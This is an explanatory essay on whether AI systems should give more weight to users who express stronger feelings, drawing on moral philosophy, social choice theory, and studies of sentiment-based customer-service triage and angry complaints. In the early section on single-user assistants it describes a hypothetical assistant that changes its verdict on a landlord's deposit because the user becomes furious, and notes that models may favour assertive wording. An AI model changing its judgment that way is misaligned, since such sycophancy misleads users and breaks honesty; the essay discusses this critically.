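# Should AI systems give more weight to users who express stronger feelings?

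## What does it mean to weight strength of feeling?

A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads text and writes replies. Companies and public bodies use these models to answer questions and sort requests, and some have begun to use them to draft decisions on behalf of a group. In all of these uses, some people express stronger feelings than others. One customer might report a fault in a single unemotional sentence, while another reports the same fault in capitals and threatens to cancel. A system that serves both must either take that difference into account or ignore it.

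Economists and political theorists have long asked whether strength of feeling, which they call intensity of preference, should count. An obvious reason to count it is that a decision that mildly pleases many people and badly hurts a few looks like a poor one, yet a majority vote would approve it. But neither people nor machines can directly observe how much someone else minds, so an AI system can only infer it from the user's message.

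### Feeling, showing, stakes and insisting

People use "strong feelings" to mean several different things. Suppose the caretaker of a block of flats is reading messages from four tenants in winter. The first was furious about a squeaking door and wrote in capitals, but had forgotten about it by lunch. The second mentions in the last line of a friendly note that the radiator in the baby's room has gone cold. The third has wanted to keep the pear tree for twenty years and says so once, politely. The fourth has asked for a different parking space five days in a row, using the same words each time.

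*Felt intensity* is how strongly a person wants or minds something, and the tenant with the pear tree feels most strongly. *Expressed intensity* is how strongly a person shows it, in words, tone, capitals, repetition or length. The message about the squeaking door shows the most, so a caretaker who answers the loudest messages first would start there. *Stakes* are how much an outcome would help or harm a person, whatever that person feels or shows. The message about the radiator has the highest stakes in this inbox, though its sender barely raised the problem. *Insistence* is repeating or pressing a demand without new reasons or evidence, as in the parking request. It may come from strong feeling, or from having learned that the caretaker gives in on day six.

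Strong feeling is easy to confuse with agitation. In *Of the causes of the violent passions*, Hume told readers to "distinguish betwixt a calm and a weak passion". He observed that a passion that has become a settled principle of action commonly produces no sensible agitation, and that the same good causes a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is remote. In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Burdman describes wanting to see a daughter again. The desire is among Burdman's strongest, yet it stays in the background during an afternoon of writing. It would turn into desperation if the next meeting came into doubt, though only a belief would have changed. Similarly, smokers report stronger cravings when they expect a chance to smoke soon. Burdman concludes that a desire's strength has several dimensions, including how it feels, how far it moves a person to act and how long it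 lasts, and that no single dimension is its real strength. So even a system that detected agitation perfectly from a message would measure only one part of how much the user cares, and that part rises when what the user wants is near or in doubt.

### Where the question comes up

In the simplest setting, one user talks to one assistant. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reports that most assistants still work this way, in a format that gives all human input a single "user" role. Giving more weight to strong feeling here means changing the answer because of it. Suppose a tenant asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit, and the assistant says the landlord probably may. The tenant writes back furious, and the assistant now rates the tenant's case as much stronger. No other user has lost anything, but the assistant has let the tenant's anger override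 its earlier judgment. This setting therefore borders on sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, against its own best judgment. Some changes are harmless or even helpful. A person writing in panic may need a shorter answer with the phone number at the top, which changes the form of the answer but not its conclusion about who is right about the deposit.

When attention is scarce, giving one person more weight leaves less for others. In a queue, that person moves up and everyone they overtake waits longer. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, offers a feature that predicts how a customer feels from the text of their first message. An earlier version of its help page said that a "very negative" message was likely to contain strong negative words, capitalized text, several exclamation marks or several negative phrases, and that repeating the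 same dissatisfaction could earn a plain "negative". These cues closely match expressed intensity and insistence. The page also said that having a problem does not by itself make a message negative, since everyone who contacts customer service is assumed to have one. That is sensible for measuring tone, but it means the score, by design, omits much of what bears on stakes.

According to its current help page, Zendesk turns sentiment prediction on by default. The business using the software decides what to do with the scores. Zendesk's *Intelligent triage use cases and workflows* suggests sending very negative tickets to a senior agent, or setting a shorter first-reply time for them so that staff handle them before lower-priority ones. This is sentiment-based escalation, which means moving a case up a queue, or to a human, because software scores the message as angry or upset. A business can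 also make the rule depend on the topic, for instance by escalating only angry messages about billing, so that priority partly reflects what is at stake. Klaviyo's *Use Customer sentiment analysis to route and prioritize support in Helpdesk* describes a similar feature in a rival product, where a language model scores each conversation from 0 to 10 and labels it so that staff can answer upset customers first. One of the sentiment labels is "Urgent", a word that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon reserves for how serious a claim is by standards others can accept, as distinct from how strongly anyone feels it.

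Hospitals also have to divide up attention, and they have a better reason to consider strength of feeling. Australian emergency departments sort patients into five categories, and the Australian Department of Health's *Triage Quick Reference Guide* (2022) sets the maximum wait at 10 minutes for category 2 and 120 minutes for category 5. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Pain levels and triage categories* matches very severe pain with category 2 and minimal pain with category 5. To measure pain, staff can ask the patient to mark a point on a 100-millimetre line. A patient's own report of pain can therefore help determine whether they wait minutes or hours. Pain differs from annoyance about a late parcel, though, because being in pain is itself a harm, so its intensity is part of what is at stake. A triage nurse also considers age and medical history, and will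 usually rank severe abdominal pain in a frail elderly patient above the same complaint in a stable 20-year-old.

In the remaining setting, everybody gets the same result, so there is no queue. An AI mediator takes in several people's views and writes one statement or proposal for all of them, and giving a person more weight means giving their views more influence on the text. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the problem. Each user *i* has a utility *U_i*, which measures how well an action serves that user, and a priority weight *w_i*. The system should choose the action that maximizes the weighted sum *w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + …*, within limits set by rules on authority and privacy. The weights come from outside this formula, and in the paper's tests they did not depend on how strongly users wrote. They followed rank in one scenario,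 where a chief executive's instruction overrode an engineer's, and were equal in another, where the model had to find a meeting time.

### Five flatmates

Five flatmates share an assistant that keeps the house calendar and drafts the house rules. One proposes starting quiet hours at midnight instead of 10 p.m. Three flatmates would each gain a little from the change, 1 unit. The other two get up at 4:30 a.m. for work and would each lose more, 3 units. Assume that the strength of each person's feelings exactly matches how much they would gain or lose.

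The change passes a vote 3 to 2. But the gains and losses add up to 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 − 3 = −3, so the flat as a whole is worse off.

The two methods disagree because they use different information. A vote needs only ordinal preferences, which rank a person's options, such as midnight above ten. The sum needs cardinal preferences, which also measure how much more the person prefers one option to another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) show that leaving out this information can lead to the wrong choice in AI training, where human raters usually mark only which of two answers is better. In their illustration, one model wins on two prompts out of three, by 0.2 each time, and the other wins on the third by 100 because it corrects a critical medical error. Counting wins picks the first model, although the second has a much higher total. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no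 training method based only on ordinal comparisons can always find the most preferred model.

A common workaround is to infer strength of preference from how often raters choose an answer, but nearly everyone will choose the version without a spelling mistake, even if they care little about the difference. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked raters how much they would pay for the better answer, and gathered more than 25,000 such judgments. A model trained on these predicted unseen payment figures with about 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on plain choices. The size of the gap is not very surprising, since training on payments should help a model predict them, but there would have been little or no gap if the figures were pure noise.

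Political theorists call the flatmates' predicament the intensity problem of majority rule, in which a bare majority that hardly cares can overrule a minority that cares a great deal. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, give the example of two couples deciding how to spend the evening after dinner. Three of the four people have mild preferences, but Mr. Smith is tired and cannot face anything except sitting and chatting. Some theorists find it obvious that Smith should have his way. Henry Mayo, whom Kendall and Carey quote, conceded that, when the problem is put in such artificial terms, letting a bare lukewarm majority overrule passionate dissenters would offend common sense and fair play, but he thought the case would not arise except possibly with alienated or permanent minorities. Robert Dahl doubted that anyone would defend majority rule for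 every situation. Kendall and Carey reject the idea that intense preferences should prevail just because they are intense, so one can recognize the problem without accepting that decisions should be made by adding up the strength of people's preferences.

Kenneth May gave a well-known formal argument for majority rule in 1952. He proved that, for a choice between two options, it is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to changes of vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that the proof represents each vote as either 1 or −1. The proof therefore excludes strength of preference from the start. It makes a good case for majority rule when people can submit only a yes or a no, but it doesn't settle whether they should be limited to those answers. Adding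 up strengths of preference can also treat all voters alike, since the total would stay at −3 if an early riser and a late riser swapped numbers.

Summing does not always protect the minority. If seven flatmates had each stood to gain 1, the total would have been +1 and the two early risers would have lost under both methods. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) raises a similar worry that when AI is trained on pooled preferences, people's distaste for controversial behaviour, such as an AI simulating a human, may be lost in a "tyranny of averages".

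### Whose 3 is bigger?

Unlike the vote, the sum also assumes that a 3 from one flatmate is three times a 1 from another. This is an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person's gain or loss is larger than another's. Whitfill and Slocum can largely set this aside in their theory because they aim to satisfy a single party, the model's developer, but five flatmates can't. Suppose each early riser's scale shrinks to a third of its size, so that each loss is recorded as 1. Their preferences are still the same, just as a table is the same when its length is given in feet. Yet the total is now 3 − 2 = +1, and the change goes through.

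Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded the modern theory of collective choice, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On that view, the −3 is an artefact of notation. Amartya Sen answered that it depends on the task. Voters may be able to provide only rankings, but a planner who has to judge which outcome is better for people may need richer information and may be justified in using it. An assistant that drafts a house rule for everyone's good is much closer to the planner's position than one that tallies votes.

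The comparison can also be useful when it is rough. Sen pointed out that one can say the burning of Rome made things worse overall, even if Nero enjoyed it. In the flat, the total stays negative as long as a point on the early risers' scale is worth more than half a point on the others'. The assistant can therefore conclude that lost sleep outweighs two more hours of noise without knowing exactly how the scales compare, if it can rule out a very lopsided ratio.

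One apparently neutral fix is to score everyone's options on the same scale, from 0 for their least favourite to 1 for their favourite. With only two options, every gain or loss is then exactly 1, so adding them up gives the same result as a vote. With more options, the scores keep some information about strength of feeling. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person content with cheap food and a person satisfied only by caviar would count as equally well off once each had what they wanted, and it is far from obvious that this is fair.

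All of this assumes the numbers are known, but the assistant has only five messages. The interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested had no separate roles for several users, so the researchers had to put everyone's words into a single user's turn, labelled by name. Suppose one late riser sends four paragraphs on how the ten o'clock rule is RUINING the flat, and the other two write "yes please". One early riser writes "I'd rather not, I'm up at half four". The other, who dislikes arguments, writes "whatever people want". Economists call such messages cheap talk, because the senders give up nothing to send them and the assistant cannot check them. Yang and colleagues warn that a model without an explicit rule for settling conflicts may favour assertive wording, though they did not measure this. An assistant that did so here might record the long complaint as a gain of 5 and the last message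 as a loss of 0. Its total would be 5 + 1 + 1 − 3 − 0 = +4, in favour of a change that would actually leave the flat worse off by 3.

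## Does a stronger feeling create a stronger claim?

Even if an assistant could read feelings perfectly and compare their strength accurately between people, there would still be a moral question about whether others owe more to the person who minds more. Much of the philosophical debate about this dates from the 1970s and 1980s. It was mostly about how a society should share out money and other resources, but the arguments also apply to anyone who has to divide up help.

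### The case for counting it

Utilitarians judge an action by the total good it does for everyone it affects. One common form of utilitarianism rests on the belief that morality is all about welfare and welfare is all about preferences. Fehige and Wessels (1998), who state this belief in *Preferences*, admit that some people now find it unsound and old-fashioned.

If satisfying preferences is what matters, it makes no difference whose preferences they are. A cleaner's preference counts as much as a chief executive's if the two are equally strong. By the same reasoning, a preference that is twice as strong counts twice as much, because satisfying it does twice as much good.

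In the weighted sum that Yang and colleagues use, a utilitarian gives every user the same weight, and the strength of a user's feelings affects only their utilities. A user who minds more therefore has more to gain or lose but gets no special standing, although this is easy to mistake for favouritism.

A vote like the flatmates' can also let a mild preference cancel out a strong fear. If one colleague thinks an office dog might be fun and another has been terrified of dogs since childhood, their votes count the same.

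In *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) explains the appeal of the idea that a society should equalize welfare before rejecting it. Money matters because of what it does for people's lives, so someone who cares only about equalizing bank balances seems to mistake the means for the end. Dworkin imagines a wealthy man writing a will for several children, one of whom is blind. Most people would think it fair for the blind child to get more, and a concern for welfare seems to explain why.

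*On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) distinguishes two meanings of "welfare". One is how good or bad a person's experiences are, and the other is how far the world matches the person's preferences, whether or not the person ever finds out. Felt intensity can apply to either, since a person can suffer intensely or want something intensely.

The case for counting feelings is stronger when the feeling is suffering. Cohen describes a man who can move his arms better than most people but has severe muscle pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would stop. The man lacks no ability in the ordinary sense, yet Cohen thinks egalitarians would want to give him the medicine. Similarly, part of the reason to help poor people in Britain with their winter electricity bills is that being cold is unpleasant, apart from anything it stops them from doing.

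A strong desire is a more doubtful basis for a stronger claim. In *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) imagines someone who wants a distant star to have a particular chemical composition. If the star does have it, that doesn't seem to make the person's life better, unless the person is an astronomer whose life's work depends on it. Scanlon also considers someone who wants an admired stranger's struggles to end in success. That desire may be strong, well informed and reasonable, but the stranger's fate does not change how well the admirer's life goes. So even an accurate report of how much someone wants something may not show how much they would benefit from getting it.

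### A monument or a decent diet

In *Preference and urgency* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Scanlon had already disputed the link between wanting something and having a claim to it. The essay begins by observing that moral arguments often need a standard for comparing one person's benefits with another's sacrifices. This is true outside utilitarianism too. A theory of fair shares, for instance, needs some way to measure the shares. Scanlon calls a standard subjective if it depends only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise.

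In a passage that Cohen quotes, Scanlon describes a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Suppose the man asks strangers for help, and either kind of help would burden them equally. Scanlon thinks he may have some claim to help with a project that means so much to him, but that it is weaker than his claim to enough food, even if he gives the two equal importance. If his claim depended on how strongly he wanted each thing, the strangers would have at least as much reason to help with the monument as to feed him.

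Both preferences in the example belong to the same man, which avoids the common difficulty of comparing different people's feelings. The man is also sincere. A defender of the subjective standard therefore cannot blame the result on bad measurement, and has to either accept it or give up the standard.

Scanlon's explanation is that an interest of this kind, unlike the need for food, might never have arisen at all. He takes this to show that the interest is peripheral from an objective point of view, however important it is to the person who has it. He rejects another explanation, that people have some control over their preferences and should bear the burden of those that take a lot to satisfy, because the history of an interest seems irrelevant to how strong a claim it creates. One person may decide to take up an activity while another drifts into it through chance encounters, and Scanlon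 thinks their claims to help with it are equally strong.

Urgency, in Scanlon's sense, depends on an objective standard of this kind. Darwall argues in *Contractualism, Root and Branch* that Scanlon's essay is about what people can legitimately demand of one another rather than what a kind friend would want for them. A friend might well help with the monument because the man cares about it so much. Strangers have less reason to help, and Scanlon worries that a subjective standard would let people make excessive demands on everyone else by attaching "inordinate importance" to minor concerns.

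In Scanlon's later theory, moral principles are rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Smith explains in *A Contractualist Moral Philosophy* that a person can reasonably reject a principle if it would cause serious hardship that an alternative would avoid. A person objecting to their place in a queue would therefore need to point to some hardship, and wanting very much to be first would not be enough.

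Scanlon concedes that the reasons for using an objective standard seem "inconclusive and possibly circular". They could be circular if, for example, people owe each other food because it is urgent, but call it urgent because they already think they owe it. Cohen adds two objections. The first is that the history of an interest matters. Suppose two people have the same expensive interest and neither can now get rid of it. One took it up knowing what it would cost, while the other acquired it before its price unexpectedly rose. Cohen thinks the second person has a better claim to help as a matter of justice.

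The other objection concerns religion. Some people are religious and others are not, so religion ought to be peripheral by Scanlon's test, yet most people think that a claim to practise religion without interference is urgent. Scanlon suggests that religion "or something like it" has a central place in everyone's life. Cohen asks how this other thing must resemble religion. If it must matter just as much to the person, then the standard again depends on strength of feeling. Cohen cannot find any other likeness that would hold for every normal life, and it is hard to think of one. The monument example still shows that the strongest preference does not always make the strongest claim, but Scanlon's explanation of why is less secure.

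### Champagne tastes

Dworkin's best-known objection to equalizing welfare concerns people who are hard to please. Someone with champagne tastes needs more money than a beer drinker to be equally content. If society should equalize welfare, the champagne drinker should get more money, and Dworkin expects most people to find that unfair. In a later example, which Cohen discusses, a man named Louis deliberately cultivates refined tastes until he needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Dworkin would refuse him the extra money because Louis would then have more than his fair share of resources.

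The objection applies less simply when the aim is to maximize total welfare instead of equalizing it. A utilitarian would not buy Louis's claret if the money could do more good elsewhere, so being expensive to please can count against a person. Queues are different, because moving someone up one place delays others about as much whoever it is. If one customer is distraught at any delay and another barely minds, total welfare is higher when the distraught customer goes first. That might be reasonable once, but if the two meet in the same queue every week, the easygoing one will always wait longer because of the other's temperament.

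Strong dissatisfaction can also come from high standards. Dworkin imagines Jack and Jill, who have similar health, resources, careers and day-to-day enjoyment. Jack thinks any busy, engaged life is valuable, while Jill thinks an ordinary life like hers is mostly a failure. Both are sincere, but Dworkin sees no reason to transfer money from Jack to Jill, because they differ only in their beliefs about what makes a life valuable.

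Dworkin argues that what matters is how much a person can reasonably regret, which depends partly on what they had a right to. Nobody can reasonably regret lacking an unfairly large share of the world's wealth. The same applies to complaints. Suppose two customers are equally angry that their parcels arrived on Thursday, but the shop had promised the first customer Tuesday and the second Friday. Only the first has a good complaint, and a system could not work that out even from an accurate measure of their anger.

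Cohen agrees that Louis should not get extra money, but only because Louis chose to develop his tastes. In another of Cohen's examples, Paul loves photography but cannot afford it, while Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul hates fishing and could not have helped hating it. Cohen would subsidize Paul's photography because Paul is unlucky that what he enjoys is expensive. On this view, a strong unmet want can support a claim to help if the person is not responsible for having it.

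That may be fairer to Paul, but it would be very hard for an AI system to apply, because the system would need to know how each user's tastes developed and whether the user could have avoided them. Cohen accepts that the view may leave political philosophy "up to our necks in the free will problem". He suggests treating responsibility as a matter of degree, but even that would be hard to judge in a support queue.

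### People who have learned to want little

Feelings can also be too weak for the stakes. Elster, in *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), starts from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he could not have them, so it seems wrong to use his indifference to justify keeping them from him. Yet if only satisfied wants matter, keeping them from him does no harm, because he no longer wants them.

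The fox has really stopped wanting the grapes. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster is describing an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, so even a perfect reader of feelings would find no hidden wish for them. Counting simple votes instead of measuring strength of feeling wouldn't help, because the fox would vote against grapes. In a separate version of *Sour grapes*, Elster says that the problem affects both cardinal and ordinal forms of utilitarianism.

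The economist Amartya Sen, as Cohen summarizes his view, held that learning to put up with adversity and smile courageously should not cancel a person's claim to help. Cohen's own example is Tiny Tim, the cheerful disabled boy from Dickens. Tim may be happier than most people who can walk, yet egalitarians would still give him a wheelchair. Cohen allows that other people's misery might sometimes be so bad that it should come first, but he argues that Tim's happiness does not by itself remove his claim.

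Low expectations can also be more common in some social groups than in others. Prospect's *Sovereign Virtue*, a review of a later book by Dworkin, cites Sen's observation that men generally learn to expect more from life than women do. Bringing men to the same level of satisfaction therefore takes more resources, so a system that tried to satisfy everyone equally would give men more. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001) is about the connection between low expectations and women's lives.

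Elster and Sen point to different remedies. Elster's definition concerns how a preference arose and, according to LibreTexts, involves no objective idea of well-being. Applying it would require asking why a person wants so little. Sen looks directly at the person's condition. Cohen explains that Sen would judge whether someone has enough to eat by how well nourished they are, not by how much food they receive or how pleased they are with it. Sen's approach is more practical for an AI system, which can ask about someone's circumstances more easily than it can reconstruct how their desires formed.

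Suppose two tenants report the same mould to a council's repair line, and it will damage their health equally, a loss of 10 each. One grew up in damp flats and hardly minds, which adds a loss of 1. The other is horrified, which adds 6. A system that considered only the strength of their feelings would treat the second case as six times as serious. If it also counted the damage to health, the totals would be 11 and 16, so the second case would be less than one and a half times as serious. The second tenant's distress would still count, but the system would no longer ignore most of the harm to the first.

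This is not a reason for a system to ignore what contented people say they want. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, observes that few commentators would entirely dismiss adaptive preferences, which are preferences people have adjusted to their circumstances. A forty-year-old man who no longer wants to be a professional footballer has adapted in this way, and nobody needs to revive that ambition.

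### What a list of needs leaves out

If feelings can mislead in both directions, an alternative is to judge claims by a list of urgent needs, such as food, shelter, health and safety. One objection is that this is paternalistic, because whoever writes the list puts their own judgment above that of the person in need.

Scanlon's partial answer is that the standards people use to decide what they owe each other can differ from those they use in their own lives. John Rawls, for example, proposed judging whether a society is fair by how it distributes income, liberties and a few other basic goods. Two people might have equal amounts of these goods while one was much happier and more successful, because the list covers only what society is responsible for providing. Similarly, strangers can decline to pay for a monument without telling the believer that he is wrong to want it, and he is still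 free to skip meals and build it himself.

This answer works less well when the helper makes decisions on the person's behalf. Suppose an assistant plans the week for a user who is often tired, and schedules physiotherapy when the user wanted to go to choir practice. The assistant has replaced the user's priorities with its own, even though the user isn't asking anyone else to give anything up and there are no competing claims to settle using the list.

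A list of urgent needs also tends to miss what matters to unusual people. It would not include the pear tree that the tenant has wanted to keep for twenty years. A broad category, such as "things that give a person's life meaning", would help, but the system would then have to find out what those things are for each person. It could hardly do so without considering how much the person cares about them. Cohen found the same difficulty in Scanlon's treatment of religion.

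The strength of a complaint can also be the first sign of a harm that nobody had thought to list as urgent. Suppose a landlord treats heating, water and broken locks as urgent, and a tenant becomes frantic about a new lamp in the hallway. The complaint looks trivial, but when the landlord asks about it, the tenant explains that the flicker causes migraines.

In this case the feeling is evidence. It gives the landlord a reason to ask a question, and the answer shows what is at stake. A feeling can also be a reason in itself, one that still counts after all the other facts are known. If the landlord had known about the migraines from the start, the tenant's panic would have added no new information about the lamp, but it would still have been unpleasant, and the landlord would have had some reason to relieve it.

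Scanlon thinks that wanting something hardly ever gives a person a reason to pursue it. The reasons usually come from whatever makes the thing seem worth wanting. If asked about the pear tree, the tenant would probably mention the shade and the blossom, and would be unlikely to add the strength of the wish as another reason. If Scanlon is right, other people should normally treat a strong want as a sign that there may be good reasons to discover.

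Matters of taste are the hardest cases for this view. If one person prefers coffee and another prefers tea, there may be no deeper reason for the difference. Scanlon and the philosopher Derek Parfit explain such cases by appealing to pleasure and pain instead of desire. Sobel (2005) argues in *Pain for Objectivists* that neither account succeeds, and that nobody yet has a plausible alternative to the view that our desires provide these reasons. An assistant ordering drinks does not need to settle this dispute. On either view, it should order what each person likes, and it has good reason to give the last cup of coffee to the person who would enjoy it most.

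### The deposit, the queue and the house rules

In each setting where AI systems encounter strong feelings, it matters whether a feeling is a reason or a piece of evidence. When a single user asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, wanting the money back is not a reason to think the landlord owes it. The user's anger might be evidence of a fact they have left out, such as a written promise to return the deposit, so the assistant could sensibly ask. If there is no such fact, the answer should stay the same. But if the user then asks whether to take the landlord to court or let the matter go, a dread of legal disputes would itself be a reason to let it go, because the user would have to live through the dispute.

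When a system decides whom in a queue to help first, it could count distress in itself or treat it only as evidence of how much is at stake. On either view, it would look more closely at an upset customer's case. The views differ only when the system has all the facts and two cases are otherwise equal. Someone who counts distress in itself would help the more upset customer first, while someone who treats it only as evidence would call the cases a tie. Helping the more upset customer first seems right when waiting is itself frightening, as it can be for someone expecting medical test results. It is less convincing when one customer is merely impatient, because the calmer customer would lose out every time. On the evidence view, the system would have to ask everyone the same basic questions, because if it investigated only when someone was upset, it would never discover how much is at stake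 for a tenant who is used to mould.

How strongly people feel matters most in shared decisions, because a choice about a pear tree or a common room may involve no urgent needs. If the system ignored how much people cared, it would have little else to go on. But it would also need to know what the feelings were about. Among the five flatmates, the early risers' strong feelings matched the sleep they would lose. A sixth flatmate who sleeps through any noise might feel just as strongly, but because he thinks decent people should be in bed by ten.

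Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, which concern a person's own experiences or situation, from political preferences about what other people should have. He leaves out the political ones when measuring how well off people are. The same distinction would help an AI mediator here. The early risers would lose sleep, so their losses belong in the total. The sixth flatmate would lose nothing comparable, and adding another 3 for disapproval would treat an opinion about how others should live as an injury. The danger is greatest with a fanatic who takes intense pleasure in subjecting others to a lesser liberty. Cohen, following Rawls, thinks that pleasure has no claim at all to satisfaction.

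The sixth flatmate should still have a say. Dworkin was asking how to distribute resources, and set aside how to share political power. People who live under a rule can reasonably expect a say in making it, even when their views are about what is right rather than what they would lose. An AI mediator could therefore put the sixth flatmate's argument to the others, who might find it persuasive, without recording it as a loss.

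## Do people who complain more angrily get more?

Angry customers may get more, whether or not their anger gives them a stronger claim. Companies dealt with angry complaints long before chatbots, so there is some evidence of how human staff respond to them. But angry customers have often had worse service as well, so to measure the effect of anger itself, researchers need complaints that differ in expressed intensity while the stakes stay the same.

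### The same complaint with exclamation marks

Glikson, Rees and colleagues, in *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease* (2019), ran four studies of more and less intense anger. They first asked 50 people with experience of service work to recall the last time a customer got angry with them. On average, the workers rated the customer's anger 4.4 out of 5. Those who recalled episodes from months or years ago remembered more intense anger than those who recalled recent ones, possibly because they had forgotten milder episodes.

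In the first experiment, 157 business students in Israel and Singapore played a bank employee. Each read a complaint from a customer who objected to a quarterly commission of 1.3 per cent and said the bank's representative had promised something else. The facts of the complaint were always the same. In the milder version, the customer was "really angry" but said please. In the angrier version, every sentence ended in an exclamation mark, and the customer added "How dare you!" and demanded compensation immediately. The students then decided how much compensation to pay.

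The Israeli students paid the angrier customer about twice as much as the milder one, while the students in Singapore paid the angrier customer only about a third as much as the milder one. Glikson and colleagues chose these countries because they differ in power distance, the degree to which people accept inequalities of power as legitimate or unavoidable. It is high in Singapore and low in Israel.

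The two countries differ in many other ways, so the researchers repeated the experiment within one country. They asked 131 MBA students at an American university whether, for example, managers should make most decisions without consulting subordinates. More than a week later, the students dealt with the same bank complaint. Those more accepting of hierarchy again paid the angrier customer less, and the others paid the angrier customer more. In the last experiment, 65 customer service workers dealt with a complaint about a $30 overdraft fee.

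| Who decided the payment | Average paid for milder anger | Average paid for intense anger |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Israel | $132 | $259 |
| Students in Singapore | $218 | $76 |
| American students less accepting of hierarchy | $67 | $129 |
| American students more accepting of hierarchy | $166 | $87 |
| Service workers, told that customers could not harm them | $27.72 | $20.62 |

Among the American students as a whole, anger made almost no difference to the payment, because the opposite reactions cancelled out.

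The researchers suggest that people who think status is always open to challenge may take an outburst as an attempt to gain the upper hand. The American students who were less accepting of hierarchy found the angrier customer more threatening, which helped to explain the extra money. The questions about threat included whether the customer was likely to harm the company's reputation or tell others about the complaint. Students who were more accepting of hierarchy paid less because the angrier message struck them as rude and disrespectful.

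Neither reaction had much to do with how much harm the students thought the customer had suffered. Anger changed how much they paid, but those who read the angrier version rated the damage about the same as the others did.

If angry customers get more because their anger is threatening, they should stop getting more once the threat is gone. In one experiment, the service workers all read a notice that customers at this firm had no power to harm staff. They paid the angrier customer about a quarter less. The earlier results would suggest a higher payment, since most of these workers were not very accepting of hierarchy. The lower payment fits the explanation but is not a clean test of it, because no comparison group handled the overdraft complaint without seeing the notice.

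The angrier customer was also ruder in these experiments, so someone who was furious but polite might have done better. The bank customer was always a man, and people may judge a woman's anger differently. The milder customer was angry too, so the results do not show whether an angry customer gets more than a calm one. Adam and Brett (2018), whom Glikson and colleagues cite, studied this in negotiations and found that people conceded more to low or moderate anger than to no anger or intense anger.

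### Who gets an answer

Customers often have to get a company's attention before anyone considers compensation. *When Social Media Delivers Customer Service* (Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann, 2018) studied more than three million tweets to seven large American airlines between September 2014 and May 2015. It identified 173,662 new complaints, and the airlines answered 46 per cent of them.

The researchers used software to group complaints with similar wording. One group contained tweets in extreme language, such as swearing at the airline and vowing never to fly with it again. The odds of a reply to these were about 45 per cent lower than for a baseline group, and the replies took longer. Another group described hardship caused by delays, such as a four-hour wait that was about to become six. The odds of a reply to these were about 14 per cent higher than for the baseline group. If the airlines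 answered 46 per cent of the baseline group, they would have answered about 32 per cent of the extreme tweets and 49 per cent of the tweets about hardship.

The airlines were more likely to answer people who described how a delay had affected them than people who mainly expressed anger. That is roughly what a company would do if it cared how much each customer had at stake, although staff may have been avoiding abuse. The groups also differed in ways other than tone, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of anger.

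Customers who tried to attract a bigger audience by tagging friends or other individuals in a complaint had about 42 per cent lower odds of a reply. Customers with more followers got faster replies, and having ten times as many followers was associated with roughly 13 per cent better odds of a reply. A survey by the researchers found no evidence that these customers spent more with the airline, and there is no obvious reason why a delay would hurt them more.

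A customer who gets a reply may still not get help. The researchers surveyed 559 customers who had received at least two replies from an airline. About 53 per cent felt worse afterwards, and only about 11 per cent said the airline had solved their problem.

### What customers learn from a reply

Helping someone who complains may also affect how they behave next time. Ma, Sun and Kekre (2015), in *The Squeaky Wheel Gets the Grease*, studied tweets from 714 customers of a telecoms company over 310 days. Their statistical model separated how customers felt about the company from their decisions to praise it or complain. This matters because people can complain for reasons other than being unhappy. The study found that the hope of redress was a major one.

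When the company stepped in to help, its relationship with the customer improved, but the customer also became more likely to complain later. In INFORMS's *Tweeting responses to complaints on social media triggers new complaints* (2015), a press release about the study, Ma says people who know the company is paying attention "are more ready to complain the next time around". The researchers still thought replying was worthwhile, because the better relationship outweighed the extra complaints.

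*Does Active Service Intervention Drive More Complaints on Social Media?* (Sun, Gao and Rui, 2021) also found that companies' replies led to more complaints, mainly because customers saw the company helping other people and learned that they could ask for help there too. Good service reduced later complaints. Some of the extra complaints may therefore have come from people who already had a problem and hadn't known where to take it, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that replying creates nuisance complainers. In both studies customers complained more often, which is different from becoming angrier or exaggerating their anger. Game theorists have modelled the possibility of such exaggeration with software that reads emotions.

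### Software that hands angry customers to a person

Under sentiment-based escalation, software responds to anger according to a fixed rule. It can score the sound of a caller's voice as well as text, and a high score can trigger a refund instead of a handover to staff. The threshold determines how angry a customer must be before the system acts. On a scale from 1 to 5, a threshold of 2 would bring in staff for mild grumbling and leave them little time for anyone else, while a threshold of 5 would bring them in only when customers were furious.

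*How angry are your customers?* (Werner, Tapuc and colleagues, 2020) found a considerable difference in sentiment between software support tickets that escalated and those that did not. This gives some reason to expect that sentiment could help warn of escalation, but it does not show that customers benefit when a company escalates their case because they sound upset.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI agent that Alibaba tested on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024, in an experiment with 647 customer-service workers. The agent handled routine chats under a worker's supervision. One monitoring program looked for frustration in the customer's wording, and another checked whether the request had gone beyond what the agent could do. If either found a problem, the worker took over. Workers could also step in on their own initiative.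 Alibaba extended the system to all its customer-service workers on 1 September.

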